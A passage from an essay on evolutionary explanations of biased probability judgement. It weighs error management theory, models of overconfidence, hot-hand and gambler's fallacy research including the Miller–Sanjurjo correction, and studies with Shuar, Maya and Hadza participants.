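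Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased if the animal treats the shape as a snake whenever a snake is more likely than a stick to produce it. This rule minimises mistakes only if snakes and sticks are equally common. Haselton and Nettle mention this condition, but McKay and Efferson object that it rarely holds. If there are nine sticks to every snake, a shape that a snake is twice as likely as a stick to produce is still a stick 82% of the time. An animal that flees from it is already erring towards caution, even though it is unbiased by this definition.

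### Why distort the belief?

A person with accurate beliefs can follow the threshold, as with the tree that might conceal a predator. Boudry and colleagues give the example of seat belts. People fasten them without believing that they are about to crash, because being thrown through the windscreen is much worse than the slight discomfort of a belt.

Haselton and Nettle overlook this because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, anyone who wears a seat belt counts as believing they will crash, even if they think a crash is unlikely.

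McKay and Efferson therefore separate biased behaviour from biased belief. They imagine a man who loses so much by missing a willing partner, and so little by being rejected, that he should approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will turn him down. He may seem to overestimate his chances even though his beliefs about them are correct.

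Distorting the belief can even do harm. Suppose the real chance of a snake is 2% but fear makes it feel like 10%. If you then apply the 5% threshold, you will walk round the shape when it isn't worth the trouble, because you have allowed for the danger twice. The distortion helps only if you ignore how bad each mistake would be and act on whatever seems more likely. Even then it may mislead you in other decisions, such as whether to spend the afternoon hunting snakes for food.

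McKay and Efferson conclude that the theory needs a further assumption, missing from earlier accounts, that something must have prevented selection from giving people accurate beliefs. For example, people who cannot judge exactly when an approaching object will reach them do better to estimate too early than too late. But they would do better still to estimate the time correctly and duck early.

They suggest that the brain circuits needed for accurate inference about everything might take too many resources to maintain, or that improving one kind of judgement might make another worse. The second idea fits badly with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of separate, specialised mechanisms.

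*The evolution of error* (2013), by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues including Haselton, suggests why selection might have favoured a bias over weighing probabilities and the costs of error. People seldom know those probabilities and costs, and combining them takes effort. A built-in bias might have been faster, taken less effort, or required only a small change to what the brain already did. Selection could also have kept a bias if every step towards a better solution made things worse at first.

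These possibilities are reasonable, but the researchers offer little evidence that any of them led to distorted beliefs. Nor do the possibilities clearly favour a distorted belief over a cautious habit. A habit of walking round anything snake-shaped is also fast and takes little effort, and it requires no opinion about how common snakes are.

People can be cautious without believing in the danger. Haselton and Nettle describe an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people watched an experimenter fill two bottles from the same box of sugar. They preferred sugar from the bottle labelled "table sugar" to sugar from the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide", though they can hardly have thought the second bottle contained poison.

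### Snakes and electric shocks

To show that beliefs are distorted, researchers have to ask people what they believe, not just watch what they do. In some of the experiments closest to probability judgement, people saw a series of pictures, some followed by electric shocks, and judged how often the two went together. Haselton and Nettle report that people overestimated the link between shocks and pictures of snakes or spiders, but not flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets. The error was largest among people who feared the animals, but others also made it when the experimenters showed the frightening pictures more often.

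Cautious action cannot explain this result, because people misjudged what they had just experienced. The contrast with electrical outlets also suggests that the error does not depend only on what is dangerous today. But the result does not show that selection favoured the overestimate itself. A shock that follows a snake may simply be easier to remember, in which case the availability heuristic would produce the same error. Selection may have made people pay close attention to snakes, with the overestimate as a side effect.

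### Judging what other people want

Haselton and Buss tested their theory on judgements about the opposite sex. They argued that ancestral men lost more by missing a willing partner than by pursuing an unwilling one, and that ancestral women lost more by trusting a man who would leave than by doubting one who would stay. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest and women would underestimate men's commitment.

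In their second study, 289 students answered questions such as how likely it is that a woman who keeps smiling at a man at a party wants to have sex with him. The scale ran from −3 (extremely unlikely) to +3 (extremely likely).

| | Average rating of women's sexual interest |
|---|---|
| Men judging women | 0.12 |
| Women judging other women | −0.34 |
| Women judging themselves | −1.69 |

The results for commitment were also in the predicted direction. On an agreement scale from −3 to +3, women rated men's interest in commitment at −1.27, while men rated other men's at −0.99 and their own at 0.55.

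However, nobody had measured how often a smiling woman really is interested, so the study could not test calibration. Haselton and Buss assumed the truth lay between women's ratings of themselves, which might be too low, and their ratings of other women, which might be too high. Those two ratings are 1.35 points apart, and the men's rating is only 0.46 above the higher one. If women slightly underrated other women's interest as well, the men could have been right.

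McKay and Efferson accept that such studies suggest a real bias in belief, since men and women judged the same behaviour differently. But they add that the two sexes might have drawn reasonable conclusions from different experiences.

The theory also predicts that men will not overestimate their sisters' interest in other men, since they have no opportunity of their own to miss. The 59 men with a suitable sister rated her interest at −1.03 on average, compared with 0.02 for other women on the same questions. But the 72 women with a suitable brother showed an even larger drop, from 1.37 for other men to −0.50 for the brother, which the researchers had not predicted. People of both sexes may just be reluctant to think of a sibling in this way.

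A rival explanation is that people assume others share their desires. *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, which tested both theories on pairs of men and women, reports that people's own interest strongly predicted how they misjudged the other person's. This fits the rival explanation, which does not require one mistake to have been more harmful than the other in the past.

### Optimism about oneself

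People also make errors that seem to be the opposite of what the theory predicts. They tend to underestimate their own risk of health problems, though overlooking an illness can be fatal. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are instead overestimating how well they can protect themselves, and that trying without success does less harm than not trying. They cite a finding that people think themselves less likely than average to be in a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

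The finding about drivers fits this reply well. But Sunstein's complaint about evolutionary stories of optimism also applies here, unless researchers identify the mistakes and their costs before measuring the bias.

### Overconfidence in contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) uses a mathematical model to test whether people who overrate themselves could outcompete people who don't. Two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger, but he can only roughly judge his rival's strength. Some individuals also overrate or underrate their own strength, and those who do best leave the most descendants.

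In the simplest version, everyone misjudges rivals by the same amount and is equally likely to overrate or underrate them. If the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight, the whole population ends up overrating itself by exactly that amount. If it is worth less than a third of the cost, an underconfident population is stable. In between, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population that judges itself accurately can also last if the errors about rivals are small.

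Accurate self-assessment does even worse in a version of the model where the errors vary in size, surviving only when the resource is worth about 0.7 times the damage from a fight. Overconfidence wins when the resource is worth more than that, and underconfidence wins when it is worth less. The bias grows as individuals become more uncertain about their rivals.

Overconfidence can be an advantage. Suppose everyone misjudges a rival's strength by 10 points in either direction and overrates their own by 10. Your real strength is 50 and your rival's looks like 55, so his real strength is equally likely to be 45 or 65.

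- If he is 65, he will claim the resource whichever way he misjudges you. You will lose the fight, at a cost of c.
- If he is 45, he thinks he is 55. Half the time he sees you as 60 and backs down, so you gain r. Half the time he sees you as 40 and fights, so you win r − c.

Claiming the resource therefore brings you r/2 − 3c/4 on average, which is a gain when r > 1.5c. If you knew your strength was 50, you would give way under the model's rule to a rival whose strength appeared to be 55. Because you think your strength is 60, you claim the resource.

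But you could also make the claim while knowing that your strength is 50, if you realised that your rival may be weaker than he looks and that the prize is worth the risk. Accurate individuals do badly in the model because its decision rule ignores the stakes and the chance of misjudging a rival. Overconfidence compensates for this. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that individuals who calculated the odds correctly and were willing enough to take risks would behave in the same way, but they argue that overconfidence is a simpler way to produce that behaviour.

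Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, considered such explanations incomplete. They distinguish biases in belief from biases in outcomes, and hold that only biases in belief can be optimal. Boudry and colleagues cite them to support the point that bold or cautious behaviour does not by itself imply a false belief. Marshall and colleagues think a satisfactory theory may have to explain how the mechanisms that produce behaviour limit what selection can achieve. Johnson and Fowler's model does not explain this, because it takes the rule for making claims as given.

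The model also explains only one kind of overconfidence, in which individuals overrate their own strength. The most persistent kind in experiments is overprecision, in which people are too certain and give ranges that are too narrow. The model comes close to assuming overprecision rather than explaining it, since everyone in it acts on a rough impression of a rival as if it were exact.

A false belief might achieve more than an accurate one if other people could detect it. The biologist Robert Trivers has suggested that someone who truly expects to win may frighten off rivals better than someone who is pretending. Johnson and Fowler left this out of their model, where rivals cannot see each other's confidence. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) includes bluffing, with penalties for bluffers who are found out, and in its model overconfidence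 and bluffing can spread together. But individuals can have different amounts of each trait, so the result does not show that a good bluffer has to deceive himself.

### Which errors the theory could explain

Johnson and colleagues suggest that most, if not all, psychological biases fit error management theory. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Rationality*, had been more cautious, treating error management as one of three sources of apparent bias, alongside heuristics and artefacts of research. Their caution seems right for base-rate neglect, which error management does not seem to explain. Overestimating the chance that a positive test means disease could be a way of playing safe, but people also neglect base rates when they judge whether Dick is an engineer or a lawyer, where neither mistake does any harm. People also answer the diagnosis problem better when it is stated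 in counts, even though the disease is just as dangerous.

Where the theory does apply, selection would have left people badly calibrated even in the ancestral environment. A forager to whom a 5% risk of a snake felt like 50% might have outlived a neighbour who knew the true risk but acted only when a snake seemed likely. But only one in 20 of the shapes she thought had an even chance of being snakes would have been a snake.

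Evolutionary mismatch is relevant only where the consequences of error have changed. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes and spiders more readily than guns, cars and electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous. Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence may once have been beneficial but now does harm in war, where losses may be larger relative to what the winner gains. If they are right, leaders who overrate their armies are making the same mistake their ancestors made, with worse consequences.

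## Streaks, simple chances and evidence from outside industrial societies

People may also make errors because events now follow different patterns. The psychologist Andreas Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett proposed an unusually specific version of this idea, in which the relevant feature of the ancestral environment is that fruit, game and water tend to occur in clumps. A forager who has just found food should therefore expect more nearby, and one who has found nothing should try elsewhere. Someone who expects the same of coins will predict heads after heads, although each toss is independent of the last. Psychologists call this expectation of streaks the hot hand, after the basketball term for a player who keeps scoring.

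### When it pays to expect a streak

Suppose you walk past a row of bushes, half of which have berries, and predict what each will have. Call the probability that a bush differs from the one before it a. If you always predict that the next bush will be like the last,

proportion of correct predictions = 1 − a

When a is 0.3, the berries are clumped and you are right 70% of the time. When a is 0.5, the order is random and you are right half the time, as you would be with any other method. You do worse than chance only when a is above 0.5, which means that bushes with and without berries tend to alternate.

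Alternation seems to be rare in nature. *Hot hand thinking in children* (Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 15 resources, including geese, cows, woodland, parking spaces and café seats. Most were clumped, fewer were random, and hardly any were evenly spread. Plants and animals often benefit from living close together, for example by finding mates more easily.

However, expecting streaks in a random sequence is harmless only if both outcomes are equally common. If 80% of bushes are bare and the order is random, predicting that each bush will be like the last is right 68% of the time, while always predicting a bare bush is right 80% of the time. Expecting streaks doesn't make anyone worse at predicting a fair coin, but it may still lead a casino gambler to keep making bets that lose money on average.

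### Students and Shuar villagers

In the first of the experiments Wilke and Barrett published in 2009, American students made predictions about fruit, birds' nests, parking spaces, bus stops and coin tosses. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they expected streaks in all of them, but more strongly in natural things than in artificial ones.

The second experiment compared 32 students in Los Angeles with 32 Shuar, who live in the Ecuadorian Amazon and get part of their food by hunting and foraging. According to Science News' *In the Zone*, they looked for fruit in a computer game, deciding in each of 100 trials whether to stay or move on. The computer placed the fruit at random, but most people in both groups said they expected patches, and they usually stayed where they had just found fruit. They also predicted 100 coin tosses. About half of the students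 and nearly all the Shuar usually predicted that the last result would be repeated. The Shuar expected streaks as strongly with coins as with fruit, while the students expected them less strongly with coins.

Wilke concluded that people expect streaks by default and have to learn that some things are random. The results fit this, but Shuar adults have also spent years finding food in clumps. They could have learned to expect streaks from that and applied the lesson to coins, while the students had learned about coins at school. The experiment therefore shows that the expectation doesn't depend on schooling or professional sport, but it doesn't show that people are born with it.

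It also doesn't show how strongly anyone believed in streaks. Someone who thinks the chance of another head is 51% and someone who thinks it is 90% will both predict heads. Any prediction about a fair coin has a 50% chance of being right, so neither does worse by predicting heads.

### Worlds that alternate

An alternating sequence is a better test, because expecting streaks then makes predictions worse. In *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, Scheibehenne, Todd and Wilke (2011) let people choose between two simulated slot machines and bet on which of two symbols would come next. Most people preferred a random machine to one that moderately alternated, though they could have won more than half their bets on the alternating machine by betting on a change. They didn't learn to do so despite extensive feedback.

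The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who led the original research on the hot hand in basketball, objected that people playing the machines might be assuming that a small sample shows the pattern of a longer sequence. If the sample happens to contain clusters, they will expect more. This is the neglect of sample size that Kahneman and Tversky described, and it doesn't depend on a history of foraging. But it doesn't easily explain why people failed to learn from the alternating machines, where even a small sample usually shows more changes than repeats.

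But the bias in these experiments was not large. Science News reports that the 238 players bet on a repeat after a win about 70% of the time on streaky machines, about half the time on alternating ones and slightly more than half on random ones. The players evidently adjusted to what they saw, but less to alternation than to streaks.

A later experiment gave weaker results. Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2014), in *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers*, tested 92 casino visitors and 72 other people from the same region. Each person made 229 bets and could choose between a random machine and one that changed symbols 70% of the time. Someone who always bet on a change at the second machine would win about 160 times, compared with about 115 at the random one. The researchers predicted that casino visitors would play the random machine more. The casino visitors chose it 47%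 of the time and the others 52%, and neither figure differed reliably from half. The researchers then noticed that some people had played only one machine. After examining the data more closely, they reported a marginally significant difference in the direction they had predicted. This is weak evidence because they did the second analysis after seeing the results.

### Children

If expecting streaks is an inborn default, young children should do it too. Wilke and colleagues tested 346 children aged 3 to 10 in the United States and Germany, and 85 American students. Participants helped a rabbit guess which of 40 places had carrots. Half of the places had them, in random order. The table shows how often people predicted a change from what they had just seen, so a figure below 50% means they expected streaks.

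| Age | Predicted a change |
|---|---|
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 40% |
| 8 | 49% |
| 9 | 49% |
| 10 | 51% |
| Students | 52% |

The younger children expected streaks, which supports the foraging explanation. But the three-year-olds expected them least among these children, and they should have expected them most if experience only weakens an inborn default. Some of them may have been tapping the screen haphazardly, which would bring their average closer to 50%. Unlike the students in the earlier experiments, the students here did not expect streaks on average. Their answers were almost exactly right for this game. Once the rabbit has found one of the 20 carrots, 20 of the remaining 39 places are empty, so the chance of a change is 51%.

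The researchers also asked participants to tap 50 places on a picture of a basketball court where raindrops would fall. People of every age put the drops closer together than randomly placed drops would be, and the youngest children did so most. This could reflect a belief that rain falls in clumps, but it is also easier to tap near the previous tap. The researchers accept that better hand control may partly explain why older children spread the drops out more.

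### Monkeys and rats

Other primates also look for food that occurs in clumps, so they might expect streaks too. Blanchard, Wilke and Hayden (2014), in *Hot-hand bias in rhesus monkeys*, tested this on three monkeys. In each round, a monkey looked towards the left or right of a screen and got a drink if it chose the correct side. The correct side tended to repeat in some sessions, tended to alternate in others, and was random in the rest.

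The monkeys did better when the correct side tended to repeat than when it tended to alternate. When the order was random, they still chose as though the last correct side was more likely to be correct again. They kept doing this for weeks, over an average of 1,244 trials in each condition, according to the University of Rochester. They had no schooling or exposure to casinos, so modern culture can't have taught them to expect streaks.

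The study tested only three monkeys, and Barrett, who took no part in it, told The New York Times (2014) that other researchers needed to replicate it. In *Risky business*, two rhesus monkeys chose between a safe option and a risky one in a different gambling task. Across seven experiments, the researchers found only one case in which a monkey tended to repeat its choice after a win and change it after a loss.

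Blanchard's monkeys may simply have been repeating whatever was last rewarded, which would make them seem to expect streaks even if they had no expectations about how food is arranged. *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases* reports that rats also gambled more often after winning a gamble, although each trial's result was independent of the last. Repeating a rewarded action is useful when food is clumped, but also whenever conditions change slowly, such as when a predator stays in one valley for a week. The animal evidence is therefore consistent with the tendency having evolved because food was clumped, but does not show that this was the reason.

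### The mistake in the basketball research

Psychologists long treated basketball as the standard example of people seeing streaks that aren't there. In 1985 Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found that 91 of 100 fans believed a player was more likely to score after making his last two or three shots than after missing them. To test this, they had 26 players from Cornell University's teams shoot from a distance at which each would score about half the time. Most players took 100 shots. On average, they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. This difference could easily have been due to chance, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

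Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the comparison was biased. The reason is easiest to see with three tosses of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, we can calculate the share of heads among the tosses that come straight after a head.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 100% |
| HHT | H, T | 50% |
| HTH | T | 0% |
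| HTT | T | 0% |
| THH | H | 100% |
| THT | T | 0% |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

All eight sequences are equally likely, but two of them have no tosses to count. The average share in the other six is

(1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%

A fair coin is still equally likely to land either way after a head. If you count tosses instead of sequences, four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads. The average over sequences is lower because it gives HHH, which has two heads after a head, the same weight as a sequence like HTT, which has only one tail after a head.

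Gilovich and his colleagues had calculated a success rate for each player and then averaged across players, which is like averaging across sequences. For a player who always has a 50% chance of scoring and takes 100 shots, the expected success rate is 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. The observed rate was 4 percentage points higher after three hits, so the difference was 12 percentage points greater than expected without a hot hand.

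When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, using each player's success rate and number of shots, players did 13 percentage points better after three hits than after three misses, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Of the 25 players they could assess, 19 did better after hits, and for five the difference was statistically significant on its own. They reached the same conclusion with a method that avoids the bias altogether, shuffling each player's hits and misses many times to see what differences chance would produce.

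Correcting for the bias changed the results of other experiments in the same way. In a study of Olympic players who took only 40 shots each, the bias was 20 percentage points, so an apparent disadvantage of 2 points after hits became an advantage of about 18. The corrected advantage was 8 points for 33 players in the American professional league's three-point contest, and 7 and 4 points in two smaller experiments with many shots per player.

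The fans were therefore right that players have hot hands, at least in controlled shooting. Miller and Sanjurjo acknowledge that fans may still see hot hands too often or overestimate their importance. But belief in the hot hand is no longer a good example of a false belief, so we don't need the representativeness heuristic or an ancestral environment to explain it. Expecting streaks from a fair coin is still a mistake. The correction also doesn't affect the experiments on foraging games, because those compare people's predictions with what came before. A child who ignored the carrots and guessed by tossing a coin would still predict a change half the time, however short the game.

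### Why people think a number is due

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that black is due after several reds. It seems at first to conflict with the foraging explanation, because people who expect outcomes to come in clumps should predict another red.

Wilke and colleagues suggest in their paper on gamblers that both mistakes come from seeing streaks in random events, since a person must see a run before expecting it to end. Natural clumps, such as the spells of rain in Pinker's example, eventually end, so a person used to them might at first expect a run to continue and later expect it to stop. But this explanation makes no clear prediction unless somebody says beforehand how long a run has to last before people's expectations change, because otherwise it fits a bet on either red or black.

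People may instead have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. Wilke and colleagues describe a study by Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold in which people judged grids of empty and filled squares. Neighbouring squares differ about 50% of the time in the most random grids, but people rated grids as most random when neighbouring squares differed 60% to 65% of the time. Someone with this idea of randomness will expect a coin she knows to be fair to alternate too much. When she sees a random sequence from an unfamiliar source, she will think it has too many streaks to be random and expect them to continue. This explanation is close to Kahneman and Tversky's view that people expect even a short sequence to resemble the process that produced it. It explains why people might make opposite predictions about a roulette wheel and a basketball player, but not why so many of Wilke and Barrett's students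 predicted heads after heads.

Roulette players may hold both expectations at once. They bet on black after several reds, but bet on more numbers after winning than after losing, as if they expected the colours to even out and their own luck to continue. The psychologist Laurie Santos made a similar distinction in The New York Times, saying that the monkeys may have expected a streak of outcomes without believing that their own actions affected it.

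The gambler's fallacy also contains some truth about short sequences. In three tosses of a fair coin, the average share of heads after a head is 42%. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) notes that this agrees with the impression that a reversal is due. Miller and Sanjurjo illustrate it with a lottery ticket. Someone tosses a coin four times and writes down every result that follows a head. You win $10 if more than half of these results are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If neither happens, the coin is tossed another four times. The ticket is worth $4, not the $5 it seems to be worth, because only four of the 16 possible sequences win and six lose.

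Suppose a person watches many short sequences of fair coin tosses and gives each sequence equal weight, regardless of how many tosses it contributes. She will come to believe that heads usually don't follow heads. Miller and Sanjurjo propose that this could help explain why people keep committing the gambler's fallacy despite experience. She would still be wrong to bet on tails, because the chance of a tail on the next toss is 50%. Her mistake is to neglect sample size, and it doesn't depend on percentages, casinos or an unrepresentative selection of events.

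The same habit would have misled a forager. Imagine that half of all bushes have berries, that neighbouring bushes match 70% of the time, and that she looks at three bushes on each trip. If she gives every trip equal weight, she will estimate on average that a bush with berries is followed by another only 62% of the time, so she will underestimate how clumped the berries are. The habit that this account uses to explain the gambler's fallacy would therefore have weakened the expectation of streaks that Wilke and Barrett attribute to foraging.

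### Simple chances without schooling

Predicting a sequence is only one kind of probability judgement. In 2014 Laura Fontanari, Vittorio Girotto and colleagues tested whether Maya adults who had never been to school could judge simple chances. *We don't need no education to weigh up chance* (2014) reports that 20 of these adults took part. In one task, participants chose which of two sets of tokens was more likely to yield a winning token. The set with the lower proportion of winning tokens had more of them in total. In another task, participants predicted whether two tokens drawn at random would have the same colour.

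A third task required them to use new evidence. As Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014) describes it, they saw eight chips, four round and four square, with five of one colour and three of another. They bet on the colour of a chip that the experimenter was about to draw. The experimenter then drew one, revealed only its shape, and let them bet again. If all four round chips and one square chip are red, and the other three square chips are green, red is the better bet at first, with a 5 in 8 chance. If the drawn chip turns out to be square, green becomes the better bet, with a 3 in 4 chance.

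The Maya adults did as well as Maya schoolchildren aged 7 to 9 and as Italian adults. People can therefore correctly update a probability judgement without schooling, written numbers or a word for probability. This finding goes further than the experiments with infants and apes, most of which didn't require combining a starting probability with new evidence.

But people could also see from the chips exactly which group was inside which. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* explains that someone can solve such a task by roughly comparing how many ways each colour could come up. People who know that a chip is square only have to look at the square ones. In the diagnosis problem, the evidence is less reliable and people can't see the groups. The Maya results fit the nested sets account as well as they fit an inborn mechanism for counts. Since people only had to choose the likelier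 colour, the results also don't show whether anyone could have told a 2% chance from a 10% one.

Errors with simple proportions occur outside industrial societies too. When people compare two equal ratios, such as 2 winning tokens out of 4 and 10 out of 20, they tend to prefer the one with larger numbers, even if they know that the ratios are equal. In *Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population*, Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2019) found this bias in a group who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. The preference is not a serious failure, because both options give the same chance of winning, but it is hard to attribute to school arithmetic.

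Judging which of two outcomes is more likely is also different from understanding randomness. *The Cultural Evolution of Games of Chance*, a history of Chinese gambling, argues that people seldom think of outcomes as inherently random unless their culture teaches them to. An experienced gambler may know that two dice are more likely to total 6 than 2 without being able to calculate the chances (5 in 36 and 1 in 36). This would explain how people could pass the Maya tests and still predict, as most of the Shuar did, that heads will be followed by heads.

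### A comparison within one people

Any difference between Shuar villagers and students in Los Angeles could be due to schooling, language, wealth, familiarity with computers or other factors. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) used a better design to study a different bias, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. They tested for this effect among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, some of whom live in isolated camps while others have more contact with markets and modern society.

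Apicella and colleagues gave participants (91 of them, according to Evonomics) lighters or biscuits, then offered to exchange each gift for a similar item or for the other good. If ownership makes no difference and people receive their gifts at random, about half should want to swap, whichever gift is more popular. The Hadza in isolated camps showed no endowment effect, while those with more exposure to markets did.

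The endowment effect concerns preferences, so this finding is not direct evidence about probability judgement. But a similar comparison could test whether modern conditions cause an error of judgement. Researchers could give the same task with chips or coins to people who share a language and a way of life but differ in schooling or contact with markets. Nobody assigned the Hadza to their camps, so those who chose to live near tourists may have differed from the start. Even so, this design rules out far more alternative explanations than a comparison between villagers and American students.

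### Living people are not ancestors

None of these groups is a sample of the people in whom human judgement evolved. The Shuar grow crops, Maya societies have farmed for thousands of years, and the Hadza have neighbours who trade and keep livestock. These groups' ancestors have been adapting to new conditions for as long as everyone else's. The way fruit grows in the Amazon also may not match how food was distributed in Africa when the relevant traits were evolving.

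Evidence from outside industrial societies can still count against particular claims. If people who have never been to school make an error, schooling can't be its only cause. If people in isolated camps don't make an error that people in otherwise similar camps do, the error isn't an unavoidable result of human nature. An error that occurs everywhere is harder to interpret, because people everywhere find food in clumps and could all have learned to expect clumps.

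None of these studies included questions about how confident people were, so they can't show whether overprecision is as common among people who live by hunting and foraging as it is in the laboratory.
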